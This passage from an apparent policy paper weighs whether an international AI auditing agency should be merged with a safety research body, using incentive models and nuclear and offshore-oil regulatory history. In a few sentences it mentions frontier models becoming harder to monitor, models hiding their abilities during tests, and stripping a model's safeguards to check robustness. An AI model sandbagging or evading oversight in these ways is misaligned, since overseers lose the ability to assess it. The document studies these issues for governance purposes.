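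Other models reach different conclusions about when to split tasks. According to *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), the economist Hideshi Itoh found in 1994 that when the principal has only one overall measure of performance, tasks should be split into separate jobs only if they compete strongly. In Balmaceda's own model, workers learn privately which tasks the performance measure rewards most and exploit that knowledge. Narrow jobs limit this gaming, but they require more workers, each of whom must receive some minimum pay. Stronger competition between tasks makes a combined job more attractive in this model, the reverse of Itoh's result. Balmaceda also finds that combined jobs work better when workers care about doing good work for its own sake, which may well describe many people who go into AI safety.

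### Careers and missions

International civil servants rarely earn bonuses, so their careers may matter more to them than the pay schemes in these models. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, analyse an official on a fixed wage whose talent nobody knows yet, including the official. Everyone can see the official's performance, but no contract can specify it in advance. The official works hard only to look talented to future employers. In the simplest version, effort rises until the cost of a little more of it equals

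δ · σ²(talent) / [σ²(talent) + σ²(noise)]

where δ is the weight the official puts on the future and the two variances describe how much talent differs between people and how much luck affects performance. Let δ and the variance of talent both be 1. If noise has a variance of 0.25, the official pushes effort up to a marginal cost of 0.8. If it has a variance of 4, as might be true of an inspector whose best work leaves no trace, the figure is 0.2.

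A companion paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999), extends the approach to government agencies and finds that having several missions weakens officials' incentives. This effect is stronger when the mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which goals the agency really pursues. According to the paper, officials who specialise have stronger incentives, and agencies with several missions get less autonomy. Reduced autonomy would matter to an auditing agency, which has to be able to report unwelcome things about its own members.

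Tirole gives a simple example of this. Suppose untalented officials fail at everything, so a single success proves that an official is talented. A talented official will then put all available effort into one task, since a second success would add nothing. Dividing effort between two tasks could be worthwhile if only success at both proved talent. Tirole also quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. Wilson's examples include diplomats who take little interest in embassy security. Inspection could be similarly neglected in an organisation run by eminent scientists.

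In the career-concerns work that Balmaceda summarises, officials should specialise in tasks that need similar talents, because their performance then shows their ability more clearly. Designing the pathogen test and running it on a developer's model need much the same talents, whereas finding a concealed data centre needs quite different ones. This reasoning would split auditing, with model evaluation assigned to the researchers. Existing institutions may be moving in that direction, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the network of AI safety institutes, has refocused on the science of evaluation.

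### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the two tasks compete. It is a stripped-down version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, without risk or measurement error, and its numbers are purely illustrative. An agency chooses research effort *r* and audit effort *a*. It earns 1 per unit of research and 0.6 per unit of auditing, because its funders find auditing harder to see. Its cost is

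*C* = ½(*r*² + *a*²) − *k·r·a*

Work on one task makes the other harder if *k* is negative and easier if *k* is positive. Inspections could make research harder, for instance, by annoying the developers on whom the researchers depend.

When each task has its own agency, the last term disappears. The research agency maximises *r* − ½*r*² and chooses *r* = 1. The auditing agency maximises 0.6*a* − ½*a*² and chooses *a* = 0.6.

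A combined agency maximises *r* + 0.6*a* − ½(*r*² + *a*²) + *k·r·a*. Setting the derivative for each effort to zero gives

*r* = 1 + *k·a* and *a* = 0.6 + *k·r*

Substituting the first equation into the second, and then solving for *r*, gives

*a* = (0.6 + *k*) / (1 − *k*²) and *r* = (1 + 0.6*k*) / (1 − *k*²)

These hold for *k* between −0.6 and 1. At −0.6 the agency stops auditing altogether.

| Arrangement | Research effort *r* | Audit effort *a* |
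|---|---|---|
| Separate agencies | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Combined, *k* = −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Combined, *k* = −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Combined, *k* = −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Combined, *k* = 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Combined, *k* = 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

The case for separation depends on the sign and size of *k*. When *k* = −0.5, combining the agencies reduces auditing, the less rewarded task, by more than three quarters but hardly affects research. When *k* = −0.1, auditing falls by only about a sixth, which governments might accept in return for having only one organisation to set up and run. When *k* = 0.5, the combined agency does more than twice as much auditing as a separate one.

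Governments could also keep the combined agency and change its rewards. With *k* = −0.5, raising the reward for auditing from 0.6 to 0.95 would bring audit effort back to 0.6, while research effort would fall to 0.7. But the reward for auditing was low because good auditing is hard to see, so governments may be unable to raise it. Cutting the reward for research to 0.3 would also restore audit effort, but research effort would drop to zero, a trade-off that separate agencies avoid.

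Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the agent's incentives depend on whether doing one task lowers the agent's own cost of doing the other. Extra value to the principal from having both tasks done has no similar effect, so the world's benefit from having both good research and good audits does not imply that *k* is positive. Some evidence suggests that shared tools and staff lower the agent's cost, but a director who thinks research and auditing are both important may still neglect one of them.

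The calculation also assumes that separation sets *k* to zero, but research and auditing could still help or hinder each other after a split. If the research body shared results that lowered the auditors' costs by 0.5·*r·a*, a separate auditing agency would choose *a* = 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, which achieves more than half of the gain from combining. If the two agencies instead recruited from the same small pool of experts, they would still compete for staff.

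### Capture and secrecy

Everyone in the example reports honestly, so more audit effort means better auditing. But real inspectors might hide what they find. Tirole argues that this risk of capture arises because officials know more than the governments they report to, which lets an interest group reward them for keeping quiet.

Dividing oversight among several regulators is one possible defence against collusion. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who pursue their own interests and may collude with the firm they oversee. In the model, splitting the tasks and the monitoring among them gives each less discretion to do harm, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The result assumes that the regulators make "safe" collusive offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. The benefit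 disappears if the regulators are honest to begin with.

Applied to AI, this would mean that one body knows how a model behaved in tests and another knows how much computation went into it, so neither could sell the developer a clean record alone. But Laffont and Martimort consider separating regulators from each other, and a research body that publishes papers and has no say in compliance is not a second regulator. Their result supports having two auditors with different information more than it supports taking research away from an auditor, unless the research body could also report suspicious results independently.

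Several regulators can also be less efficient than one. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, argues that governments use two regulators because their ability to commit themselves is limited. In that model, having two regulators reduces the profit the firm earns from knowing more than they do, but it also makes the allocation of resources less efficient. Tirole discusses another defence, limiting officials' discretion through rigid rules. A treaty could oblige inspectors to report every undeclared run above the compute threshold, and this would work in a combined agency too. Such a rule would be harder to write for the pathogen test, where someone has to interpret the score.

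Research and auditing can also conflict over secrecy, because researchers build reputations by publishing, while auditors may need to keep their tests confidential. In a piece summarised by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Canadian safety institute argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, but it would withhold sensitive details, such as biological datasets and ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It wants to prevent misuse and contamination, which occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data. A research body that published its pathogen test in full would give developers the questions in advance. If it kept the test secret, it would lose some of the credit that makes research better rewarded than auditing.

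## The case against separation: auditors need research

An auditing agency that did no research would avoid some conflicts of interest, but its inspectors might know too little to catch a careful violator. A group of American advisers made this argument in detail in 1946, when deciding how an international agency could control atomic energy.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The consultants started out looking for a way to make inspection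 work, but seven weeks later they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. Their account is in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The obvious scheme, to let countries develop atomic energy but forbid them to make bombs, would have been hard to police because much of the work is the same for both purposes. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what the operator meant to do with it, and they would face similar questions at every stage from the mine to the weapon. One diffusion enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked. Rivalry between countries made this harder,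 since a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating had a reason to start a secret programme.

Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science. They could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a state planning to cheat would conceal the discoveries that made cheating possible. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the agency had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as any evader. Their example was the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, which were enormous and used enormous amounts of power. They thought such plants would probably always be like that, but no law of nature ruled out a compact method. Inspectors who did not know about such a method would keep looking for the wrong kind of building. The agency therefore had to do its own research and development, even on atomic explosives,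 so that it would be the first to know when a safe activity had become dangerous.

The consultants doubted that a pure inspectorate could hire good people. Auditing accounts and looking for bad faith would give inspectors a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and contrasted them with the able young people who joined the airlines because air transport was growing. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, in Famous Trials' online copy, adds that a mere policing function "would neither attract nor hold" the scientists the agency needed. The consultants also warned against giving the agency a monopoly of the whole field, because open and partly competitive research elsewhere would keep its experts in touch with outsiders and help to prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding".

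The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as operating small research reactors. Inspectors would seldom have to judge intentions, because a uranium mine opened by anyone but the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose.

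Much of the inspection would happen during other work. The Authority's scientists would visit licensed laboratories as both researchers and inspectors. Its engineers would visit power reactors mainly to give advice, and Barnard and colleagues expected them to learn more that way than by inspecting directly. Geologists surveying for ore would find out where someone might mine it secretly. The Authority could also choose a plant design because it was easy to audit, which an outside inspectorate could not do.

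Most of this simplification comes from the monopoly. An agency with excellent laboratories would still have to guess at countries' intentions if they controlled the mines and reactors. The nearest equivalent in AI is Belfield's first plan, which would make frontier training legal at only one site. The arguments about knowledge and staffing apply to any auditing agency, with or without a monopoly.

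Barnard and colleagues openly gave the Authority the dual purpose of development and control, and they saw the close link between them as an advantage. To keep the Authority accountable, they suggested oversight by a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, working somewhat like the US Congress's budget and investigating committees. This would help, but the Authority's engineers would still inspect reactors whose designs the Authority had approved and perhaps improved. They would have the same reasons to overlook a flaw as inspectors whose colleagues wrote the pathogen test.

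### What the Baruch Plan kept and changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority and its research. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the Authority should lead the world in atomic knowledge in order to "comprehend, and therefore to detect, misuse". Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives.

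Baruch's team also weakened the Authority's claim to the mines after mining interests objected, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress. Baruch paid less attention to the idea that inspection should grow out of development work. His main additions were punishment for violators and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups opposed the sanctions and thought of their own plan as a warning system. The consultants estimated that if a country seized one of the Authority's plants, other countries would have about a year before it had enough bombs to be a serious threat.

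The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban atomic bombs first and destroy them within three months of an agreement, while the United States would give up its bombs only once a control system was working. According to Wu, the Soviets also refused to give up the veto and objected to international ownership and to inspection on the scale the Americans wanted, which they saw as violations of sovereignty. The talks reached a stalemate in 1948 and ended in November 1949, soon after news of the first Soviet nuclear test.

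It is unclear whether a different American proposal would have succeeded. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. But their objection to international ownership applied to the report too, if anything more strongly. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

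The failure is very weak evidence about whether inspectors need research, because the Authority was never created. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, look to this period for lessons about other powerful technologies and, according to Summerscales, conclude that countries put their own security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy increases mistrust. Those lessons are about reaching an agreement, and an agency would still need competent inspectors afterwards.

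The consultants had expected uranium to be scarce enough to control, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be more abundant, and Summerscales says that control of the mines was no longer workable. They had also hoped to "denature" nuclear material by contaminating it so that it would still work in reactors but not easily in bombs. Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in practice. These two important technical misjudgements, made by some of the best-informed people in the world, support the consultants' advice that the agency should keep re-examining its rules. They are weaker support for the claim that the agency should run reactors itself.

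The IAEA's history counts against the strong form of the staffing argument. Wu points out that its inspectors were professional inspectors, not researchers who also inspected. People were evidently willing to do the job, though this doesn't show how good they were or whether research posts would have attracted better people. The IAEA also gets outside help, since its inspectors train at Los Alamos on instruments, many of which the laboratory developed.

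### How well the argument fits AI

The argument about knowledge fits AI well because developers know how they trained a model, which failures they found and which tests they practised on, while an inspector has to reconstruct all this from what the developer hands over. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An agency that adopted a good pathogen test and then stopped doing research could, within a few years, be relying on a test that no longer works well.

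Compute thresholds also become less effective over time. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Better algorithms and cheaper chips both contribute, but only better algorithms weaken a threshold that counts operations. If the two contribute equally, better algorithms reduce the operations needed by a factor of about 3.2 every two years. A model that once needed 10^26 operations would then need about 3 × 10^25 after two years and 10^25 after four, well under the illustrative threshold. To adjust the threshold, the agency would have to know how fast algorithms are improving, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their best ones secret.

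The 1946 remedy is harder to apply to AI. The US government then held much of the critical knowledge, so Barnard and colleagues could plan for it to hand that knowledge over in stages. Today the knowledge is spread across several companies that are still advancing quickly. Chatham House expects that a "CERN for AI" focused on safety would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to explain them. An auditing agency would be in the same position. To know as much as the developers through its own work, it would have to become a frontier developer itself, which would be very expensive and would create the conflicts of interest that developers have.

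The staffing argument probably applies much more to some of the agency's jobs than to others. Working out whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test is an interesting scientific problem, and people may want to do it without also building models. Counting chips is closer to the work the consultants had in mind in 1946. But interesting work may not be enough to attract people. Chatham House warns that a public research body could be less attractive if it lags behind, and would need incentives that can compete with industry.

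Ho and colleagues also worry that their proposed AI Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers may do their best work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and companies need in-house staff who understand the risks. Chatham House adds that researchers who leave the companies would be less able to monitor risks on the spot. They would also learn of discoveries late, because even companies that publish their safety concerns do so after a delay.

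An auditing agency that hired the same researchers away from companies would do similar damage and find it harder to repair. Ho and colleagues suggest that safety researchers at companies could hold dual appointments or advisory roles in the Project. An auditor can't offer such roles to researchers at a company it is auditing, because they would be judging their own employer. But merging the research body with the auditing agency would not help, since it would bring neither closer to the developers. The worry is a reason for good access to companies, and perhaps for hiring fewer people away from them. It is a reason for a merger only if there are too few experts to staff two bodies properly, which may well be true in the first years.

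### Ways to stay competent without a merger

An auditing agency could have its own small research unit to rerun the research body's tests, try to get a dangerous model to pass them, and recommend when to retire them. The unit would take scarce experts away from other work, and a dozen people could hardly cover biology, cybersecurity and chip design. It would also compete with inspections for money, though on a smaller scale than in the worked example on competing tasks. If it started writing the official tests, the agency would again be defending its own work, so it would be better for the unit to look for flaws in tests than to design them.

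Secondments would bring in more recent knowledge. A researcher from a developer or the research body could spend two years at the agency before returning. Someone from a developer would need a cooling-off period before judging that company's models, and another before returning to work where a rival's secrets would be useful. If the agency pays for one idle year after each two-year secondment, it pays three years' salary for two years' work, and the researcher's knowledge of the frontier becomes outdated during the idle year. Shorter cooling-off periods might be enough for people from a research body that does not build models, since they have less to gain from a lenient or harsh finding.

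The agency could also pay outside laboratories to develop a test or check a result. This would give it access to specialists it could not employ all year. But it would still need staff who could specify the work and recognise a bad answer. Some of the best laboratories may also work for developers or belong to a government under inspection. And a contract can take months to arrange when inspectors need an answer in days.

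A legal right to technical information would deal most directly with the developers' advantage. Chatham House gives the example of aerospace, where companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. A treaty could similarly oblige AI developers to tell the agency about new training methods, known failures and the results of internal tests. The agency would then learn of discoveries sooner. But this would also put many valuable secrets in one place, which would tempt spies and make some states refuse to sign. And a developer determined to cheat would leave the important discovery out of its report, as Barnard and colleagues feared states would.

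The legal right and the small research unit seem to be the minimum. The right is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand what the developers disclose, and the unit would fall behind if it saw only published work. Secondments and contracts could fill particular gaps, and the agency could do without them for a while if the conflicts of interest were too serious.

### Research for inspection and research for development

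How much research an auditor needs depends on what the research is for. Research for inspection makes it easier to check whether someone is following a rule. It includes finding ways to fool the pathogen test, measuring how fast algorithms improve, and learning what a concealed data centre looks like from outside. Research for development makes the technology more capable or useful. A training method that makes models more reliable is valuable safety research, but here it counts mostly as development, because an inspector needs to recognise the method and judge whether it works but does not need to have invented it.

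Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to do research for both development and inspection. Designing better power reactors was development, and surveying for uranium served both purposes. Their proposed explosives research was meant to support inspection, since the Authority had to know whether a new material or method could make a bomb. But finding out would have meant learning how to make new kinds of bomb, and Wu lists the Authority's right to do weapons research among the questions that still divided the negotiators in 1947. AI research can raise a similar problem. To find out whether someone could remove a model's safeguards, researchers may have to remove them, which creates a more dangerous model.

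An auditor needs research to carry out inspections, but merging with a safety research body would mainly help it test models, and would help much less with finding hidden data centres or tampered chips. The Atomic Development Authority would have had an advantage in finding hidden facilities because it would have run the industry itself. Its staff would have known from experience how much power an isotope separation plant needs, and people who run large data centres have similar knowledge of training runs. An AI agency could hire some of those people without running a frontier laboratory.

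The best argument for letting auditors also do development is that some knowledge comes only with practice. Barnard and colleagues distinguished theory, which people can pass on in words or formulas, from know-how that came only from making atomic weapons. Similarly, someone who has never trained a large model may not notice that its training records are too tidy to be real. Former developers arrive with this experience, but it goes out of date. The agency could keep it reasonably current by having its staff train small models, far below the compute threshold, and practise falsifying the records to see whether colleagues can tell. Staff would still miss problems that appear only at the largest scale, so for those the agency would have to rely on access to the developers' own runs.

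## What happened when national regulators were split or merged

Governments have reorganised nuclear and offshore oil regulators because of conflicts of interest and missing expertise. These cases illustrate both problems, but it is hard to tell what the new structures achieved by themselves, because governments usually reorganise a regulator after an accident or a scandal, when they are also ready to spend more and pass stricter laws. Most of the splits separated regulators from people promoting an industry, and only the French case is directly about whether researchers and regulators belong in the same organisation.

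### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed it. These two jobs conflicted most clearly in the dispute over emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, a backup system had to flood the core before it melted. As reactors got larger in the 1960s, the AEC's experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. The safety of the large new plants therefore depended on the backup system, but the experts had little experimental evidence that it would work.

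The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But it diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more plutonium than it uses, according to *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history by the NRC, the regulator that replaced it. The AEC's own regulatory staff complained. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor for the results to prove much, but the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder, and utilities were pressing it for faster licences.

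Reactor development had crowded out safety research, as the economic models predict when tasks compete. The regulators wanted more safety research, but the people developing reactors controlled the money. The equivalent in AI would be a joint laboratory that trains frontier models and cuts the budget for the pathogen test when the next training run becomes more expensive, and moving the inspectors out of that laboratory would not restore the budget.

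Public hearings on emergency cooling lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own experts. One critic said that having the same agency develop and regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". The energy crisis of 1973–74 made a split more urgent, but for a different reason. Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The AEC's two successors, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), started work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

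The original bill would have made the new regulator rely on ERDA's staff and outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), objected that the separation would be incomplete unless the regulator had its own research staff. It expected most of the AEC's 54 managers of reactor safety research to move to the regulator. They would still hire contractors to run experiments, mostly in laboratories that would belong to ERDA, but they would choose the research questions. The committee also wanted the regulator to have guaranteed access to ERDA's information and facilities, and the power to license some of ERDA's demonstration reactors. Congress kept the research office, and under *42 USC 5845* its director may report directly to the commissioners.

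The committee's figures make it possible to separate the effect of the split from growth that was coming anyway:

| | 1974, inside the AEC | 1975 request, inside the AEC | 1975 plan, separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory staff | 1,400 | 1,745 | 1,923 |
| Operating budget | $54 million | $68 million | $125 million |
| Safety research in that budget | Not included | Not included | $53 million |

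About two thirds of the planned new posts (345 of 523) did not depend on the split. Some of the others were for the commissioners and their secretariat, whom the AEC had counted elsewhere. Without the research money, the separate regulator would have had about $72 million, only $4 million more than the AEC had requested for its regulators. The committee put the net cost of creating both agencies at about $4 million a year, so most of the $53 million for research must have come from existing budgets. These figures are plans from June 1974, not audited spending, but they suggest that the split mainly moved control of safety research from the developers to the regulator.

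Regulation had also been getting stronger before the split. The AEC's spending on it rose from $9 million in 1969 to $54 million in 1974. In 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its battles and said the agency's role was to be a referee. A writer in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly recalls that the regulatory staff had challenged the rest of the AEC in healthy ways. The writer blames the institutional pressure on the congressional committee, and a separate regulator would still have answered to Congress.

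The NRC took over the same licensing and rule-making work. Its historian thinks the main difference was that the NRC had the final say, so plans for developing reactors were less likely to override its safety judgments. That authority did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open and the emergency cooling started as designed, but operators working with confusing instruments reduced it to a trickle. One accident is little evidence against the split, but it shows that an independent regulator with its own researchers can still be studying the wrong part of the problem.

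### Competing mandates and offshore oil

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan compared US federal agencies using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which George W. Bush's budget office used to grade federal programmes on their design, planning, management and results. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored lower on average than both agencies that only regulated and agencies that did no regulation.

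This supports separation, though not very strongly. Governments don't assign mandates at random, and an agency with several jobs may have been given harder ones. The scores also depend partly on clear goals and good paperwork, which are easier to produce with a single mission. An agency could score badly for these reasons and still inspect well. Carrigan himself thinks combining functions can make sense where they need close coordination.

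His main case is the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Many critics concluded that the agency had gone easy on companies because they brought in so much revenue. The department then divided the agency's work among three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

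Carrigan doubts this explanation because the revenue and offshore staff already worked in separate divisions. He gives more weight to politics. Presidents and members of Congress had wanted more offshore oil for years, with considerable public support, and the agency had responded. If he is right, a separate safety bureau would face much the same pressure the next time oil became expensive. After the spill, the department also tightened its rules on well design and Congress paid for more inspectors, so a better safety record would not show that the split had worked.

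For AI, his reading suggests looking at what governments want from an agency as well as how it is organised. Member governments that badly want access to frontier models could press even an agency that only does audits to approve those models quickly.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Japanese parliament set up an inquiry, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator,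 TEPCO.

The inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA made no rule about it. NISA told operators they need not prepare for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. It accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights without checking whether it was valid, although power companies had been improperly involved in producing it. TEPCO missed a 2009 deadline for checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines and moved the deadline to 2016 on its own, and NISA failed to make it hurry.

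Some of this looks like the conflict of interest that separation is meant to remove, and the inquiry said NISA's place inside the ministry made the problem worse. But it also said a lack of expertise had resulted in "regulatory capture". An agency that can't work out how high a tsunami might be has to take the industry's word for it. The inquiry also thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed on, and TEPCO had adopted, measures that American regulators ordered after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. NISA needed people who followed foreign practice closely enough to know about those measures and see why they mattered.

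Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. It was outside the industry ministry, but that was evidently not enough to stop it from deferring to the operators. In 1991 one of its panels left preparations for severe accidents to the operators' own judgment, and according to the inquiry, the commission went along with TEPCO's inaction much as NISA did.

The inquiry recommended that a new regulator be independent of operators, politics and the bodies that promote nuclear power. It also called for staff who met international standards, exchanges with foreign regulators, and a strict "no-return rule" barring staff from returning to the organisations they came from. It warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem. But Parliament had already passed the law creating the new regulator in June 2012, a couple of weeks before the inquiry reported.

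Japan separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion when the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 with five commissioners. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. Many of its first staff came from NISA, which limited how much could change at once. But parliament made severe-accident measures compulsory and let the authority apply new standards to old reactors, which NISA had largely left to voluntary action. In 2014, less than two years after it opened, the authority brought technical expertise in-house by absorbing the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate body that had done technical analysis for NISA.

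The new authority has been much stricter with operators. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first refusal under the new standards. NISA would probably not have done this, but the change can't be credited to separation alone. The authority also had stronger legal powers and more expertise than NISA, and the public was watching it closely after a disaster that forced about 150,000 people to leave their homes.

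### The French merger

France had two public bodies for nuclear safety, and neither had the job of promoting nuclear power. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) inspected plants and made the regulatory decisions. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave expert opinions. In 2024, IRSN delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN, including 179 formal opinions (ASNR, 2025). This division of work resembles having an AI research body assess the pathogen test and an auditing agency decide what to do about the result.

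In February 2023, while it was planning new reactors, the government announced that it wanted to merge the regulator and the institute. A law of 21 May 2024 created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which took over on 1 January 2025. ASNR (2026) describes the reform as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, and says the new authority has the regulator's duties and almost all of the institute's. Supporters hoped that pooling experts and inspectors would help the state handle the new reactor projects. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one speaker presented the law as more about preventing accidents than about merging administrations.

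The same speaker said the institute had done its job well, citing favourable reviews by the national audit office and the body that evaluates French research. Unlike the American and Japanese reforms, the merger was therefore not a response to failure, and its supporters had to show that it would improve on an institute that worked.

Opponents of the merger between ASN and IRSN included three former presidents of OPECST (parliament's office for assessing science and technology) and many IRSN employees, according to the encyclopedia article *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*. The Assemblée nationale voted at one point to keep the two bodies separate, but parliament later approved the merger. In *Alerte sur le projet de fusion* (Salmon, 2023), a Green senator took the matter to the national commission that protects the independence of health and environmental expertise. The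 trade union confederation CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that the person who makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it.

Here the researchers need protection from the decision-makers, whereas the earlier worry was that inspectors would defend their colleagues' research. Suppose the experts conclude from the pathogen test that a model is dangerous, and the agency has promised the developer an answer by Friday. If the experts belong to another organisation, they can publish their opinion, and the agency has to explain why it disagrees. If they belong to the agency, a manager can ask for a milder draft, and outsiders may never learn of the disagreement. But separate experts may spend months on questions that don't affect the decision, and the decision-makers may never learn enough to challenge them.

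A merged body can reduce the first danger with rules about who writes an opinion and when it becomes public. ASNR, the new authority, reported in March 2026 that in its first year it had settled how it would publish expert opinions and had set up an ethics committee. The committee advises on staff who move between ASNR and the organisations it oversees. Management wants to encourage these moves because specialists are scarce. The protection from the publication rules depends on whether ASNR publishes the experts' own wording, preferably before the decision.

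The merger has gone fairly smoothly administratively. The authority started without a state budget for 2025, an issue OPECST raised with its president at a hearing. Even so, it had 2,085 staff, including 325 inspectors, and a budget of €380 million for the year. By March 2026 its board considered it "fully operational", although managers were still merging two computer systems and preparing to renegotiate employment agreements.

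The authority has also continued to do research. In November 2026 it opened facilities at Cadarache for studying passive safety systems, which are meant to give it the knowledge to assess new reactor designs independently, according to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026). It still buys outside expertise. A few weeks earlier it had invited independent firms to bid for the review of an environmental study by the utility EDF for two planned reactors, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). A new AI agency should expect many more gaps in its expertise than this authority, which has more than 2,000 staff.

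We can't tell much from this about whether the merger has made decisions better or worse. The favourable judgments come mostly from the authority itself, and two years is a short time for a problem that would probably develop slowly, as experts learned which opinions were unwelcome. A better test would compare how often published expert opinions disagreed with final decisions before and after 2025. Fewer disagreements could mean either better communication or more pressure on experts, but a sharp fall on the most expensive reactor projects would be worrying. A change in the regulator's behaviour would be easier to trace to the merger in France than in Japan, because France mostly recombined existing staff and duties without first giving the regulator sweeping new powers.

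### From national regulators to international bodies

The American and Japanese reforms separated regulation from promotion while giving regulators more research or technical expertise of their own. They support keeping an AI auditing agency separate from a joint laboratory that builds frontier models, but if anything they are evidence against taking research away from the auditors. The French merger went further by putting nearly all the safety research under the regulator, and its results are still unclear.

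Unlike all of these regulators, an international auditing agency would inspect states, which would also vote on its budget and could withdraw from the agreement. The NRC licenses companies, and a company that dislikes a decision cannot leave US jurisdiction and keep running its American reactors. Moving research to a separate institution would not remove the pressure that states could put on the auditors.

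National reforms also relied on legislatures that could rearrange institutions by law. Congress could move research managers and their money from one agency to another. The Japanese inquiry had to use parliament's legal powers to get evidence of collusion from NISA after several requests failed. Nobody has comparable powers over the members of an international agency. Splitting such an agency would probably require negotiating a second agreement, and some states might join the research body but refuse the audits.

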